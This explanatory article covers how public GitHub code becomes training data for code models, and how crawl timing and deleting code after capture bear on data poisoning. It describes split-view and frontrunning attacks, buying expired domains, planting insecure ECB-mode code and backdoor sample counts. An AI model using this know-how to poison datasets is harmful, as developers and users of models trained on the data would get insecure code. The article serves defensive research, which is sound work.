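# Crawl timing and deletion after capture in the poisoning of public code

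## How does public code become training data, and where does timing enter?

Language models that write code, such as those behind the assistant GitHub Copilot, learn from code that programmers have published. Much of it comes from GitHub, a website where anyone can open an account and upload a project. Dataset builders copy millions of these projects, clean the copies automatically and pass them on to whoever trains a model. Hardly anyone reads the code during this process, which creates an opportunity for data poisoning, in which someone adds material to a training set to change how the trained model behaves.

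Deleting code from a public site does not delete copies already made. Someone could therefore publish harmful code, wait for a crawler (a program that visits sites and copies what it finds) to capture it, and then delete the original. A reviewer who later looked for the code at the old address would find an error page. Whether this works depends on the order of a few events, and therefore on how public code becomes training data.

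### The parts of Git that matter here

Most of these projects use a program called Git to record their changes. A repository is a project's files together with their recorded history. When a programmer records a state of the project, Git stores it as a commit and computes a commit ID. The ID is a hash, a string of characters computed from the commit's content, so any change to that content gives a different ID. A branch is a movable label that points to the newest commit in a line of work. Every repository on GitHub has a default branch, usually called "main" or "master", which visitors see first.

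A dataset that records only "the main branch of this project" may point to different code next week, so careful researchers record the commit ID, which always refers to the same state of the code. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of vulnerable components in construction software, resolved the default branch of each of 904 repositories to an exact commit ID and then retrieved the complete list of files for that state.

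A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. A force-push overwrites a branch's published history by pointing the branch to a commit that need not build on the old one, so the old commits drop out of the branch. Ordinary deletion removes a file only from the newest state and leaves every earlier version in the history, which is usually far larger than the current code. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) found that all versions of all files came to a median of 19 times the current code in a random sample of repositories, and 89 times in 25 mature projects. A dataset that takes only the newest commit misses nearly all of this, including code that somebody adds and removes between two visits of the crawler, which a dataset built from full histories would pick up.

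### From a repository to a trained model

The best-documented process is that of BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. BigCode built the code datasets known as The Stack and trained the StarCoder models on them. Other developers publish less. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, note that the developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder did not disclose their training data. It is reasonable to guess that closed pipelines resemble the open ones, but this is only a guess.

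Builders of a code dataset first need a list of repositories, which they can get from GH Archive, a public record of events on GitHub. According to the announcement of *The Stack*, its builders collected 220.92 million repository names from GH Archive for the first version and could download files from 137.36 million public repositories. They could not download files for the other 38% or so. Owners deleting, renaming or closing their repositories would produce such a gap, though the totals do not separate these causes. The collection took several months, so the builders could have downloaded a repository long after it was listed.

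The next step is to fetch the code, which can come from a source other than GitHub. For the second version, Lozhkov and colleagues took it from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically visits repositories and keeps copies of what it finds. They used the latest commit on the main branch in the most recently archived state of each repository. A file's capture time in that dataset is therefore the time of the archive's last visit, which may have been well before they assembled the dataset.

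The Stack v3 went back to crawling GitHub directly. According to the article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, its crawler downloaded one snapshot of each repository's default branch at the newest commit, without the history. The documentation of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* reports 224 million repositories and gives the commit ID of each snapshot, so a user can at least tell which state the crawler captured.

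Filtering then removes what the builders do not want. For the second version this meant:

- files under commercial or copyleft licences (copyleft obliges users to share derived works on the same terms);
- machine-generated files, files with extremely long lines, and files that consist mostly of encoded data;
- solutions to the tests on which the builders meant to evaluate the model;
- files that matched a signature of known malware, 59,442 out of 654 million.

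Fifteen annotators also reviewed about 1,000 file types and excluded 130 of them. These checks remove junk, but a tidy, working program with a weak security setting would pass them all, and a scanner for known malware would not be expected to flag it.

Duplicate removal is more of an obstacle to an attacker. Lozhkov and colleagues broke each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (words or symbols) and estimated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of files, which is the number of runs two files share divided by the number of distinct runs across the two. They grouped files with a similarity of about 0.7 or above and kept one file from each group. They preferred files from repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and more forks, and broke ties by latest commit date. An attacker who plants the same file in a hundred repositories therefore gains little, because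 ninety-nine of the copies would be removed.

Before training, developers could also ask BigCode to leave their code out. By the deadline, 91 users and organisations had done so, and BigCode removed 1,561 repositories. Deleting a repository from GitHub does not by itself send BigCode a request.

A self-contained dataset includes the content itself, as The Stack v3 does; Hugging Face advertises that training can start once the download finishes. An index-only dataset lists where the content is, and users download it themselves. The Stack v2 released its source code as a list of Software Heritage identifiers (SWHIDs), which point to the archive instead of GitHub. Builders also correct datasets after release. Version 1.2 of *The Stack* dropped further opt-outs and some files flagged as malicious, a removal that BigCode calls "not exhaustive" in the release history. Users who had already downloaded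 version 1.1 still had those files on disk.

The last step is training. The three StarCoder2 models trained on their data between 4.5 and 5.3 times each, so a file that survived all the earlier steps appeared in training about five times.

### What poisoning does to a code model

For example, a programmer who encrypts data with the standard AES cipher has to choose a mode. One old mode, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and the pattern leaks information about the message. Suppose a training set contains planted files in which every call to the cipher selects ECB. A code model learns which continuation is likely in a given context, so it will learn from these files to suggest ECB, even to programmers who have never seen the planted files.

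*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports this experiment. In a completion system built on the language model GPT-2, the attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. A version aimed at a single repository reached 73% there and almost never put ECB first elsewhere. Both figures come from model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model directly on the crafted files. Schuster and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who can only add files to the training corpus, as with public repositories, and found that this attacker could steer the suggestions too.

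Their paper, presented at a security conference in 2021, appears to be the first demonstration of poisoning on code completion, and it is the earliest of the eight attacks that *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, also describe an attacker who publishes altered files that a crawler eventually collects for training. In *Poison with Style*, by Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), the attacker instead trains a bad model and offers it for download, so the paper's sample counts don't apply to planted repositories.

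The best estimate of how many poisoned samples are enough is 250 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents worked at every size while 100 did not. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. However, these were text models, and the planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

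Newer work reports the poisoned share of the training data rather than a count. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured some effect when one part in 200,000 was poisoned, again starting from general web text. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, report success on code models at very low poisoning ratios. These experiments do not establish that the count of 250 carries over to code, but if it did, one modest repository could hold all 250.

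### Five times

Five moments decide what becomes of planted code:

- planting, when the code becomes publicly visible;
- capture, when a crawler or archive copies the repository;
- detection, when a maintainer, the platform or a dataset builder discovers the code;
- deletion, when the code disappears from its source;
- training, when a model learns from the copy.

The exposure window is the time from planting to deletion, and the detection delay is the time from planting to detection. A dataset that copies only the current state of a repository will include planted code if capture happens during the exposure window. Later changes to the repository do not affect the copy.

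An invented repository shows this. Its owner publishes a small encryption library full of ECB calls and takes it down after ten days.

| Day | Event | Repository on GitHub | Copy held by the dataset builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planting | Public | None |
| 4 | Capture | Public | Complete |
| 10 | Deletion | Gone | Complete, unchanged |
| 60 | Detection by a user of the dataset | Gone | Complete until the builder removes it |
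| 200 | Training | Gone | Whatever the builder has kept |

If the crawler had come on day 12, it would have found nothing, and the ten days of exposure would have had no effect. Because it came on day 4, the deletion on day 10 mainly makes the reviewer's work harder. The commit ID in the dataset still identifies the exact state that the crawler copied, but GitHub no longer shows that state at the old address, so the reviewer has to rely on the copy. If the dataset were index-only and listed just the repository's address, a user who downloaded on day 60 would get nothing from that repository.

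If somebody detects and reports the files on day 60, the builder still has 140 days to remove them. Detection on day 250 would come too late for the model, because removing a file from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Further training on clean data may help somewhat. Souly and colleagues found that a planted behaviour in a text model with 6.9 billion parameters faded slowly under such training, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

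### The owner and the intruder

An attacker's control over this depends on who owns the repository. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) distinguish sustained control over a web resource from the ability to change it for a few minutes before someone notices. They studied image collections and Wikipedia, but the distinction also applies fairly easily to code.

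A repository's owner has sustained control over its contents. Code models learn from thousands of repositories, as Schuster and colleagues note, and each owner can add or change files in their own without a separate maintainer's approval. The code can stay up for as long as the platform allows, so the owner can wait for the crawler without knowing when it will come. Timing matters to the owner mostly when deleting the code. Deleting it before capture wastes the attempt, while waiting long after capture gives others more time to find it. If the dataset is index-only, the owner may also be able to change the content after it is listed, which is known as split-view poisoning.

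An intruder changes a repository that belongs to someone else, perhaps through a stolen account or a contribution that slips past review, and has only until the maintainer notices. Carlini and colleagues put the condition in symbols. If the snapshot happens at time *t* and detection takes a time Δ, a change made at time *s* ends up in the snapshot when

*t* − Δ ≤ *s* ≤ *t*.

On Wikipedia, where Δ averages a few minutes, a change made at a random moment will almost certainly miss the snapshot. The intruder therefore has to predict *t* and act just before it, which is called frontrunning poisoning. The Wikipedia average does not apply to code. A reviewer may see a bad change to a busy project before it is published, while a bad change to an abandoned project may remain for years.

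The intruder does have one advantage, the repository's standing. Schuster and colleagues observe that builders typically choose popular repositories, judged by their stars. *Beware What You Autocomplete* uses a corpus of repositories with at least 100 stars, which an owner's ten-day-old project would rarely have. The Stack datasets set no such threshold, but they do keep a popular repository's version of a file over its near-duplicates.

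A maintainer who reverts a bad change normally adds another commit, which leaves the intruder's version readable in the history, but an owner who deletes the whole repository also removes its history from the site.

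## What did the split-view and frontrunning study find?

In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues collected the best measurements of how an owner or an intruder could use timing. Earlier researchers had shown that poisoning as little as 0.001% of a large uncurated dataset could make a model fail in a chosen way, but it was less clear how an outsider would get the bad data in. The attacker would seemingly have to guess which parts of the web a dataset builder would copy.

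The study covered ten image datasets and Wikipedia. None of the ten datasets contains code, so the study's numbers are at best a rough guide for code repositories.

### What the attacker can do

Carlini and colleagues call the index-only datasets described earlier "distributed" and the self-contained ones "centralised". The distributed image datasets list web addresses, each with a caption or label. Maintainers leave the downloading to users because the images can fill hundreds of terabytes and copyright or privacy rules may prevent them from sharing copies.

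The attacker in the study has little money and no special skill. They know which addresses are in the dataset, since the list is public, and can change what a few of them return. They can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list, and they have no inside help. Split-view poisoning also works only if users don't check their downloads against a fingerprint of the original. Frontrunning works only if the curator takes some time to notice a bad change.

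A repository owner can publish something new while a dataset builder is still collecting, whereas the attacker in the study mostly has to take over something that a dataset already includes.

### Buying expired domains

People lease domain names, typically by the year, and anyone can take over a name when its lease lapses. The new holder can put any image at the old addresses, which the dataset still lists with their old captions. The new holder doesn't need to predict when people will download the images, because they control the domain throughout.

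To find out how common this was, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, which are often slow and expensive to buy. They ranked the rest by images per dollar to see how many images a given budget would buy.

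| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
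| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

The best-known result is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year, or roughly 41,000 and 75,000 images respectively. For $10,000, the share would have been at least 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on which of the ten datasets was targeted.

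The first few dollars yield the most images per dollar, because a handful of cheap domains host many images each. For LAION-400M, raising the budget from $60 to $10,000, an increase of more than 160 times, yields only about six times as many images.

Older datasets were generally more exposed, as one would expect, because domain registrations expire over time. But even COYO-700M, which was released on 30 August 2022 while the study was under way, was vulnerable from the start. On the day of its release, an attacker with $10,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.15% of its images. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the list of images, and some of the domains they collected first had already expired.

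### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain helps an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and recorded who requested the missing images. Their server received about 15 million requests a month.

Most of the work was in telling search engines and other crawlers apart from people who were downloading a dataset. An IP address counted as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six purchased domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for that dataset. For CC-3M, these rules reduced the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

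The researchers counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. This doesn't quite match the table, where the monthly minimums add up to 115, or about 690 in six months. Either figure is probably an undercount, because the rules for identifying downloads excluded anyone who spread a download across several IP addresses. The rules also miss people who download only part of a dataset, which seems to be how most people use the largest ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en.

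Some users finished downloading the list within hours, while others took several weeks. So an index-only dataset has no single capture time, and two people who start on the same day can get different content. About 77% of the traffic appeared to come from one program, img2dataset. Carlini and colleagues added an optional fingerprint check to it, which would protect most users if they turned it on and the dataset supplied the fingerprints.

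### What 1,000 images did to a model

Carlini and colleagues next tested whether an attacker, who can't change the captions, could poison a model by changing the images alone. They used a CLIP model, which learns from captioned images to tell which text fits which picture. They trained it on a private copy of LAION-400M, so no one else received a poisoned image.

For the first attack, the researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions attached to cheap expired domains. For each label, they replaced the images behind 1,000 of those captions with one unrelated picture. After training, the model gave the picture the chosen label in 60% of cases.

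The second attack targeted Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses CLIP to recognise sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. The researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe, again 1,000 times each. The filter then blocked the harmless pictures more than 90% of the time according to the main text, or 90% according to the appendix. The domains for each attack would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

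A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, which is an alarmingly small share. However, there are a few reasons to be careful with it:

- Training a CLIP model is expensive, so the researchers ran all twenty attacks in one model. That model had about 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the data. There is no obvious reason why the attacks would help each other, but the experiment didn't test one alone.
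- With ten pictures per attack, 60% means six pictures. Another ten could easily have given a noticeably different rate.
- The model went through its data 32 times. The StarCoder2 models went through theirs about five times, so a planted file would have had far less repetition.
- Each attack changed how the model treated one particular picture. Getting a code model to suggest ECB to strangers requires a change that carries over to programs the attacker has never seen.

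The experiment shows that an attacker can use captions somebody else wrote if there are enough suitable ones to choose from. A code file has no separate caption for a maintainer to set in advance, and whoever writes the file controls both the code and its comments.

### Predicting when Wikipedia would be copied

The frontrunning part of the study concerns Wikipedia, which almost anybody can edit, though an attacker can't keep control of a page for long. Developers train many language models on Wikipedia, and it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so dataset builders use the copies it publishes, known as dumps.

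In 2022, Wikipedia began a dump of its English edition on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several processes ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order. The job took nearly a day, so an attacker had to know both when it started and when a process would reach a particular article.

This turned out to be fairly predictable. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, published the start of each dump live, and the speed hardly changed from one dump to the next. An article captured five hours into the last dump would come up about five hours into the next one:

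predicted capture time = start of this dump + (capture time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

Wikipedia didn't publish the capture times of individual articles, so Carlini and colleagues estimated them from the edit history. If a dump contains one edit to an article but not the next, the article was captured between the two. For a rarely edited article, that gap could be several days. But Wikipedia captured the articles in each block in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the gap much further. A straight line fitted through the resulting intervals gave past capture times with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Predictions for the following dump were mostly within about 30 minutes of the times estimated afterwards.

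### How long bad edits lasted

The calculation also depends on how quickly editors undo a bad change. Measuring this directly would have meant vandalising Wikipedia, which the researchers thought unethical, so they used existing edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use when undoing a change, assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it, and measured the time between the two.

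About half of these reversions came within five minutes, but some took so long that the average was 2.5 hours. The average of a few minutes usually given for Wikipedia, which Carlini and colleagues cite from earlier research, is closer to the median of these reversions than to their mean. The slow reversions matter more here because an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took longer than that.

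The method is biased towards short times. It starts timing too late if the vandalism came several edits earlier, and it leaves out malicious edits that nobody ever noticed.

### The chance of success

An attacker's edit has no chance if the dump process has already copied the article, but if it comes too early, an editor may undo it before the copy is made. The attacker therefore wants to make the edit shortly before the article is copied.

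The condition given earlier, *t* − Δ ≤ *s* ≤ *t*, treats the capture time and the detection delay as known. Carlini and colleagues replace both with estimates. They suppose that the attacker edits each article at its predicted capture time plus some adjustment *a*, which is the same for all articles. The share of edits that end up in the dump is then at least

*A*(*a*) = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ) × (1 − *L*ᵢ)

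where the sum runs over all *N* articles. *L*ᵢ covers the late failures: it is 1 if the edit to article *i* comes after the earliest time at which the capture could have happened, and 0 otherwise. *p*ᵢ covers the early failures, and is the probability that an editor undoes the edit before the latest time at which the capture could have happened.

Suppose the predicted time for an article is 14:00 and the true time lies between 13:40 and 14:30. An edit at 14:00 counts as a failure, because the process may have already passed the article at 13:40. An edit at 13:30 is early enough, but it must last until 14:30 to guarantee that it is included. About 32% of edits would last that hour, so this article contributes 0.32 to the sum. The formula is strict because it uses the worse end of the interval in both cases.

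With the best value of *a*, the result for English Wikipedia was 6.5%. For 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were more vulnerable than English. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. But some very small editions got low figures because they have so few edits that the capture times are hard to estimate, and the formula counts that uncertainty as failure.

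Carlini and colleagues describe 6.5% as the part of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but they don't expect anyone to reach it, because someone who tried to edit millions of articles within a day would run into rate limits and IP bans. The figure makes more sense as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot, about one in fifteen. An attacker who needs one particular article would probably fail, but those odds are quite good for someone who can choose among many. The researchers picked the best *a* with hindsight, which raises the estimate, but they also allowed only one attempt per article, which lowers it.

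The 6.5% figure doesn't measure whether a model would learn from these edits. Carlini and colleagues didn't change any articles or train a language model on altered ones. They argue that the attack is practical because 6.5% is far above the share needed in earlier poisoning experiments, but the experiments they cite used image models. A bad edit would also have to survive any filtering a dataset builder applied to the dump.

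For code, I would put more weight on the method than on the percentages.

How well an outsider can predict the capture and how long a bad change lasts also determine the outcome for code repositories, where both need to be measured again.

### Common Crawl

An appendix to the paper covers Common Crawl, a public archive that revisits the web about once a month. Its crawl of September and October 2022 contained 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains, and 1.3 billion of their addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

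The attack on Common Crawl combines features of the other two. The attacker buys an expired domain that the crawler has visited before and waits for the crawler to return. Nobody moderates the content, so the attacker has no reason to hurry. The attacker can also link to new pages for the crawler to discover, adding material that was never in the archive. This makes the attack the closest case in the study to an owner who publishes a new repository and waits.

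Carlini and colleagues didn't carry out the attack, but they recorded visits to domains they had bought. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the responses they logged. Others were crawled relatively little in three years, including some they had held since December 2020. The researchers deliberately returned errors from their domains, and Common Crawl seems to give lower priority to sites that repeatedly fail to return a page, so a working site might have been crawled more. A domain owner can wait indefinitely for a crawl, but the wait may still be long.

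The appendix also shows how much filtering can increase a text's share of a dataset. One megabyte of text is about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. If it gets through the selection for CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, it becomes about 12 millionths of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia and Kenya. The study has no figures for programming languages, but one can infer from these that a modest repository could make up a noticeable share of the training data for a rare programming language.

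### What has changed since

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps. It stopped the mid-month dumps in January 2026 and began publishing a new set of exports, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It also deprecated the old files that contain full histories or the current version of every page. The new exports draw on a central store of page content, and the Foundation says one of the tables involved is updated daily. If so, the timing of an attack may depend on when an edit enters the store, and the 2022 timetable would no longer apply to these files.

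The older system still produces the "pages-articles" file, which the Wikimedia Foundation has no plan to remove. The file contains articles without their discussion pages or histories, so it is a natural choice for training a model. The 2022 timings may still roughly hold for it, except that it now appears once a month. Wikimedia says it made the change for reliability. Neither of the remedies that Carlini and colleagues proposed, copying articles in random order or holding the copies for review, appears in its public record of the work.

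No one seems to have formally repeated either measurement since 2024. The closest follow-up is OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets*, an informal check on a security wiki that looked for cheap expired domains in October 2023 and concluded that many people could still afford the attack. The prices and percentages above therefore describe 2022. Since then, more domain leases will have expired, and six of the ten datasets have added fingerprints that let users reject a changed image.

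## When do code datasets take their copies, and who can know in advance?

In 2022, an attacker could predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia would copy an article. The copying times of code datasets are much harder to predict. The code for the three versions of The Stack was copied by three different methods at irregular intervals, and their builders seem to have published the dates only after the copying had finished.

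### Version 1: eight months of downloading

The builders of version 1 took their list of repositories from GH Archive. *World of Code* (2020) describes the archive as an hourly log of public GitHub activity since 12 February 2011. The log contains none of the repositories' files.

BigCode took repository names from events between 1 January 2015 and 31 March 2022, and downloaded the repositories between November 2021 and June 2022. The two periods overlap, so BigCode presumably kept adding names while the downloads were running.

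Version 1 therefore has two cutoffs. A repository needed recorded activity by the end of March 2022 to get onto the list, but its files could still change until BigCode fetched them, possibly as late as June.

An outsider probably could not have timed an attack to these downloads. According to BigCode's *Milestones*, the project was announced on 26 September 2022, about three months after the last download, and the dataset was released on 27 October. Even someone who had heard of the plan earlier would have needed to know the order in which a cluster of computers was working through 220.92 million repository names.

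Investigators also have little information about when a file was copied. For each file, BigCode gives the commit ID of a repository that contained it and the dates of that repository's first and last stars, but no download time.

### Version 2: one cutoff, many capture times

Lozhkov and colleagues built version 2 from Software Heritage's graph of 6 September 2023, a dataset that links the archive's files, folders and commits into complete states of repositories. They also used GH Archive data up to 14 September for details such as licences and stars. Version 2 covered 104.2 million repositories, and its documentation, BigCode's *the-stack-v2*, gives 6 September as the cutoff.

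The archive copied each of the 104.2 million repositories on its last visit to that repository, not all on 6 September. If it visited a small project in March 2021 and hadn't returned by September 2023, the dataset would have the code from March 2021. It would miss anything the owner planted in 2022 but still include code that the owner deleted that year.

Unlike version 1, this dataset includes the date of the archive's visit for every file, so an investigator can look up the capture time directly. The visit date is also better evidence than the date on a commit. BigCode describes one of its commit dates as "reported by the committer", who can set it to almost anything.

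To predict a capture time, an outsider would have had to predict when the archive would visit a particular repository, which the next section covers. Knowing the date of the graph would not have been enough. BigCode had more than 1,100 members by then, so some people may have known that a new version was coming, but they couldn't have predicted the archive's visits from that alone.

StarCoder2's training data also included GitHub issues, the discussion threads attached to repositories, which were captured far more quickly. Lozhkov and colleagues took them from GH Archive, a public log that collects new events every hour, so a message posted to an issue would normally reach it within about an hour. Deleting the message from GitHub later presumably leaves the log unchanged.

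Lozhkov and colleagues filtered issues to remove bot comments and very short messages, among other things, but they describe no filter that checks whether a message is still online. Issues often contain code, and they probably have the shortest exposure window of any route into a documented code dataset. No one appears to have tested whether poison in issue threads affects a model.

### Version 3: a crawl with no published start

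For version 3, Hugging Face combined all repositories in GH Archive with all GitHub addresses that Software Heritage had recorded by 18 May 2025. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the crawl skipped forks with fewer than five stars. Forking a planted repository many times would therefore add very little.

The documentation does not give the crawl's start date. If the crawl began after 18 May, it lasted at most 81 days and copied an average of at least 32 repositories per second. It could have started earlier, using the names from GH Archive.

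Either way, most copies are probably older than 7 August, some by weeks or months.

Hugging Face gives the commit ID for each repository but no capture time. An investigator could still estimate one for an active project using GH Archive, which records when people publish commits. The copied commit was the newest on the default branch, so the crawler must have copied the repository after someone published that commit and before anyone published the next one. That interval might be a few hours for a busy project, but it could cover the whole crawl for an abandoned one.

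Carlini and colleagues could narrow such intervals further for Wikipedia because it copied its articles in a known order. Without a known order for the GitHub crawl, one repository's capture time is of little use in estimating another's.

Hugging Face also changed which copy of a duplicated file it keeps when the repositories have equal numbers of stars and forks. Version 2 kept the copy with the latest commit date, whereas version 3 prefers a copy with a permissive licence, and then the one in the repository created earliest. If an attacker copied somebody else's file into a new repository and altered a few lines, version 2 could have kept the attacker's copy in such a tie, but version 3 would usually discard it.

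Hugging Face released version 3 in July 2026, about eleven months after the crawl ended.

### Other ways code gets into training data

Google and GitHub have offered a collection of public code through BigQuery, Google's database service, since 2016. Google's *GitHub on BigQuery* (29 June 2016) announced it with more than 2.8 million repositories. It held the latest version of 163 million files, according to GitHub's *Making open source data more available*. BigCode lists AlphaCode, BLOOM, CodeGen and InCoder among the models that used it. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, says that BigCode also took commits from a public BigQuery service.

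It is unclear how often Google updates these tables. Lifehacker Australia reported at the launch that updates would be regular, but Google's announcement gave no dates. junluo-aspecta (2024) wrote in a GitHub question, *How do you obtain the latest data from table 'bigquery-public-data.github_repos.languages'*, that one of the tables had last changed in 2022. This is one user's remark about one table, so it is weak evidence. If the tables containing code stopped updating at the same time, nothing planted since then could have entered them, but anything harmful already in them would remain.

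Common Crawl is the most regular of these sources. It crawled from August 2 to 16, 2025 (Common Crawl, *August 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), and again from October 5 to 19, publishing the October archive on the 23rd (Common Crawl, *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025). It was still publishing archives in August 2026. Someone who follows these releases can guess roughly when the next crawl will start, but would not know when in the two weeks a particular page will be copied.

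Most code on GitHub is probably not in any given Common Crawl archive. The October archive had 2.61 billion pages from the whole web, while Hugging Face found 43.9 billion files in its GitHub crawl. Even if every page had been a different GitHub file, the archive would have covered about 6% of those files.

Companies also crawl GitHub for themselves. OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million repositories for Codex, an early code model, but didn't release the data. NVIDIA publishes lists of the files it used, and its most recent addition has a GitHub cutoff of 30 September 2025. Each entry gives a repository, a file and the first seven characters of a commit ID, but no capture time.

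Crawling GitHub may also be getting slower. *Constructing a Frontier Code Pretraining Dataset for Fun and Profit*, a 2026 blog post about rebuilding one of NVIDIA's datasets, reports that GitHub has been tightening its limits on automated requests for several years. The blogger took the files from Software Heritage instead. Slower crawls make capture times harder to guess, and if more builders turn to the archive, more datasets will depend on what it captured during its visits.

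The table compares these sources with the Wikipedia dumps that Carlini and colleagues studied. The values in the last column are estimates based on the published methods, except the Wikipedia value, which the researchers measured.

| Source | Collection period | Published | Date known beforehand? | How precisely could an outsider predict one capture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | November 2021 to June 2022 | October 2022 | Apparently not | Not even to the month |
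| The Stack v2 | Archive visits up to 6 September 2023 | February 2024 | Apparently not | Only by predicting the archive's visits |
| The Stack v3 | Unknown start to 7 August 2025 | July 2026 | Apparently not | Not to within weeks |
| GitHub tables on BigQuery | From 2016, possibly until 2022 | June 2016, with later updates | No dates announced | Unclear |
| Common Crawl, October 2025 | 5 to 19 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 | Roughly, from past crawls | About two weeks, if it visits the page at all |
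| GH Archive (events and messages, no files) | Every hour since February 2011 | Hourly | Yes | About an hour |
| English Wikipedia, 2022 | From the 1st and the 20th of each month | After each dump | Yes | About 30 minutes |

For the GitHub crawls, outsiders had no equivalent of Wikipedia's fixed dates, fixed order and steady speed. An intruder who expects a maintainer to notice a bad change within a day or two would mostly be guessing when to make it.

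### What a cutoff reveals

An investigator who knows when an attacker planted something can use published cutoffs to rule out datasets collected too early to contain it. For example, if The Stack v3 is a model's only source of code, that model's training data can't include code first published after 7 August 2025.

A dataset's stated cutoff is much weaker evidence that earlier code is included than that later code is excluded. The crawler may have visited before the code was planted or after it was deleted, the repository may not have been on the crawler's list, or filtering may have removed the file. As the March 2021 example shows, the effective cutoff for a particular repository can be years earlier than the stated one.

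Developers also usually train a model on more than one source of data, and they may add newer material late in training. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for the language model Nemotron-3-Nano gives a data cutoff of 25 June 2025 for pre-training (the long first stage, on very large amounts of text and code) and 28 November 2025 for post-training, which shapes how the model responds to requests. Code planted in September 2025 would have been too late for the pre-training data but could still have entered the post-training data.

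NVIDIA (2026) gives the collection period for a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, as "2013 to December 2025". Such a long period is almost no help in working out when a crawler copied a repository. NVIDIA gives the same period for the testing and validation data, even though it puts their share of the dataset at 0%, so it may not have filled in these fields very carefully.

Even so, NVIDIA discloses more than the developers of Code Llama and DeepSeekCoder did.

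### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the format. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the duty applies to models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

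The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for data that providers scrape from the web, the summary must name the crawlers, give the period of collection and describe the content. Providers must also list the large public datasets they used. *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that they must describe how their crawlers behave and give details of the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. According to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?* by ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software, the template also asks for the latest date on which the provider acquired or collected data.

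These summaries should make it easier to find out whether a model was trained on code from a particular source. If a provider lists The Stack v3, anyone can look up the commit IDs in that dataset. It will remain much harder to learn what a provider collected in its own crawl of GitHub. The template covers domains, and millions of repositories share GitHub's, so a provider could presumably comply without identifying any repository.

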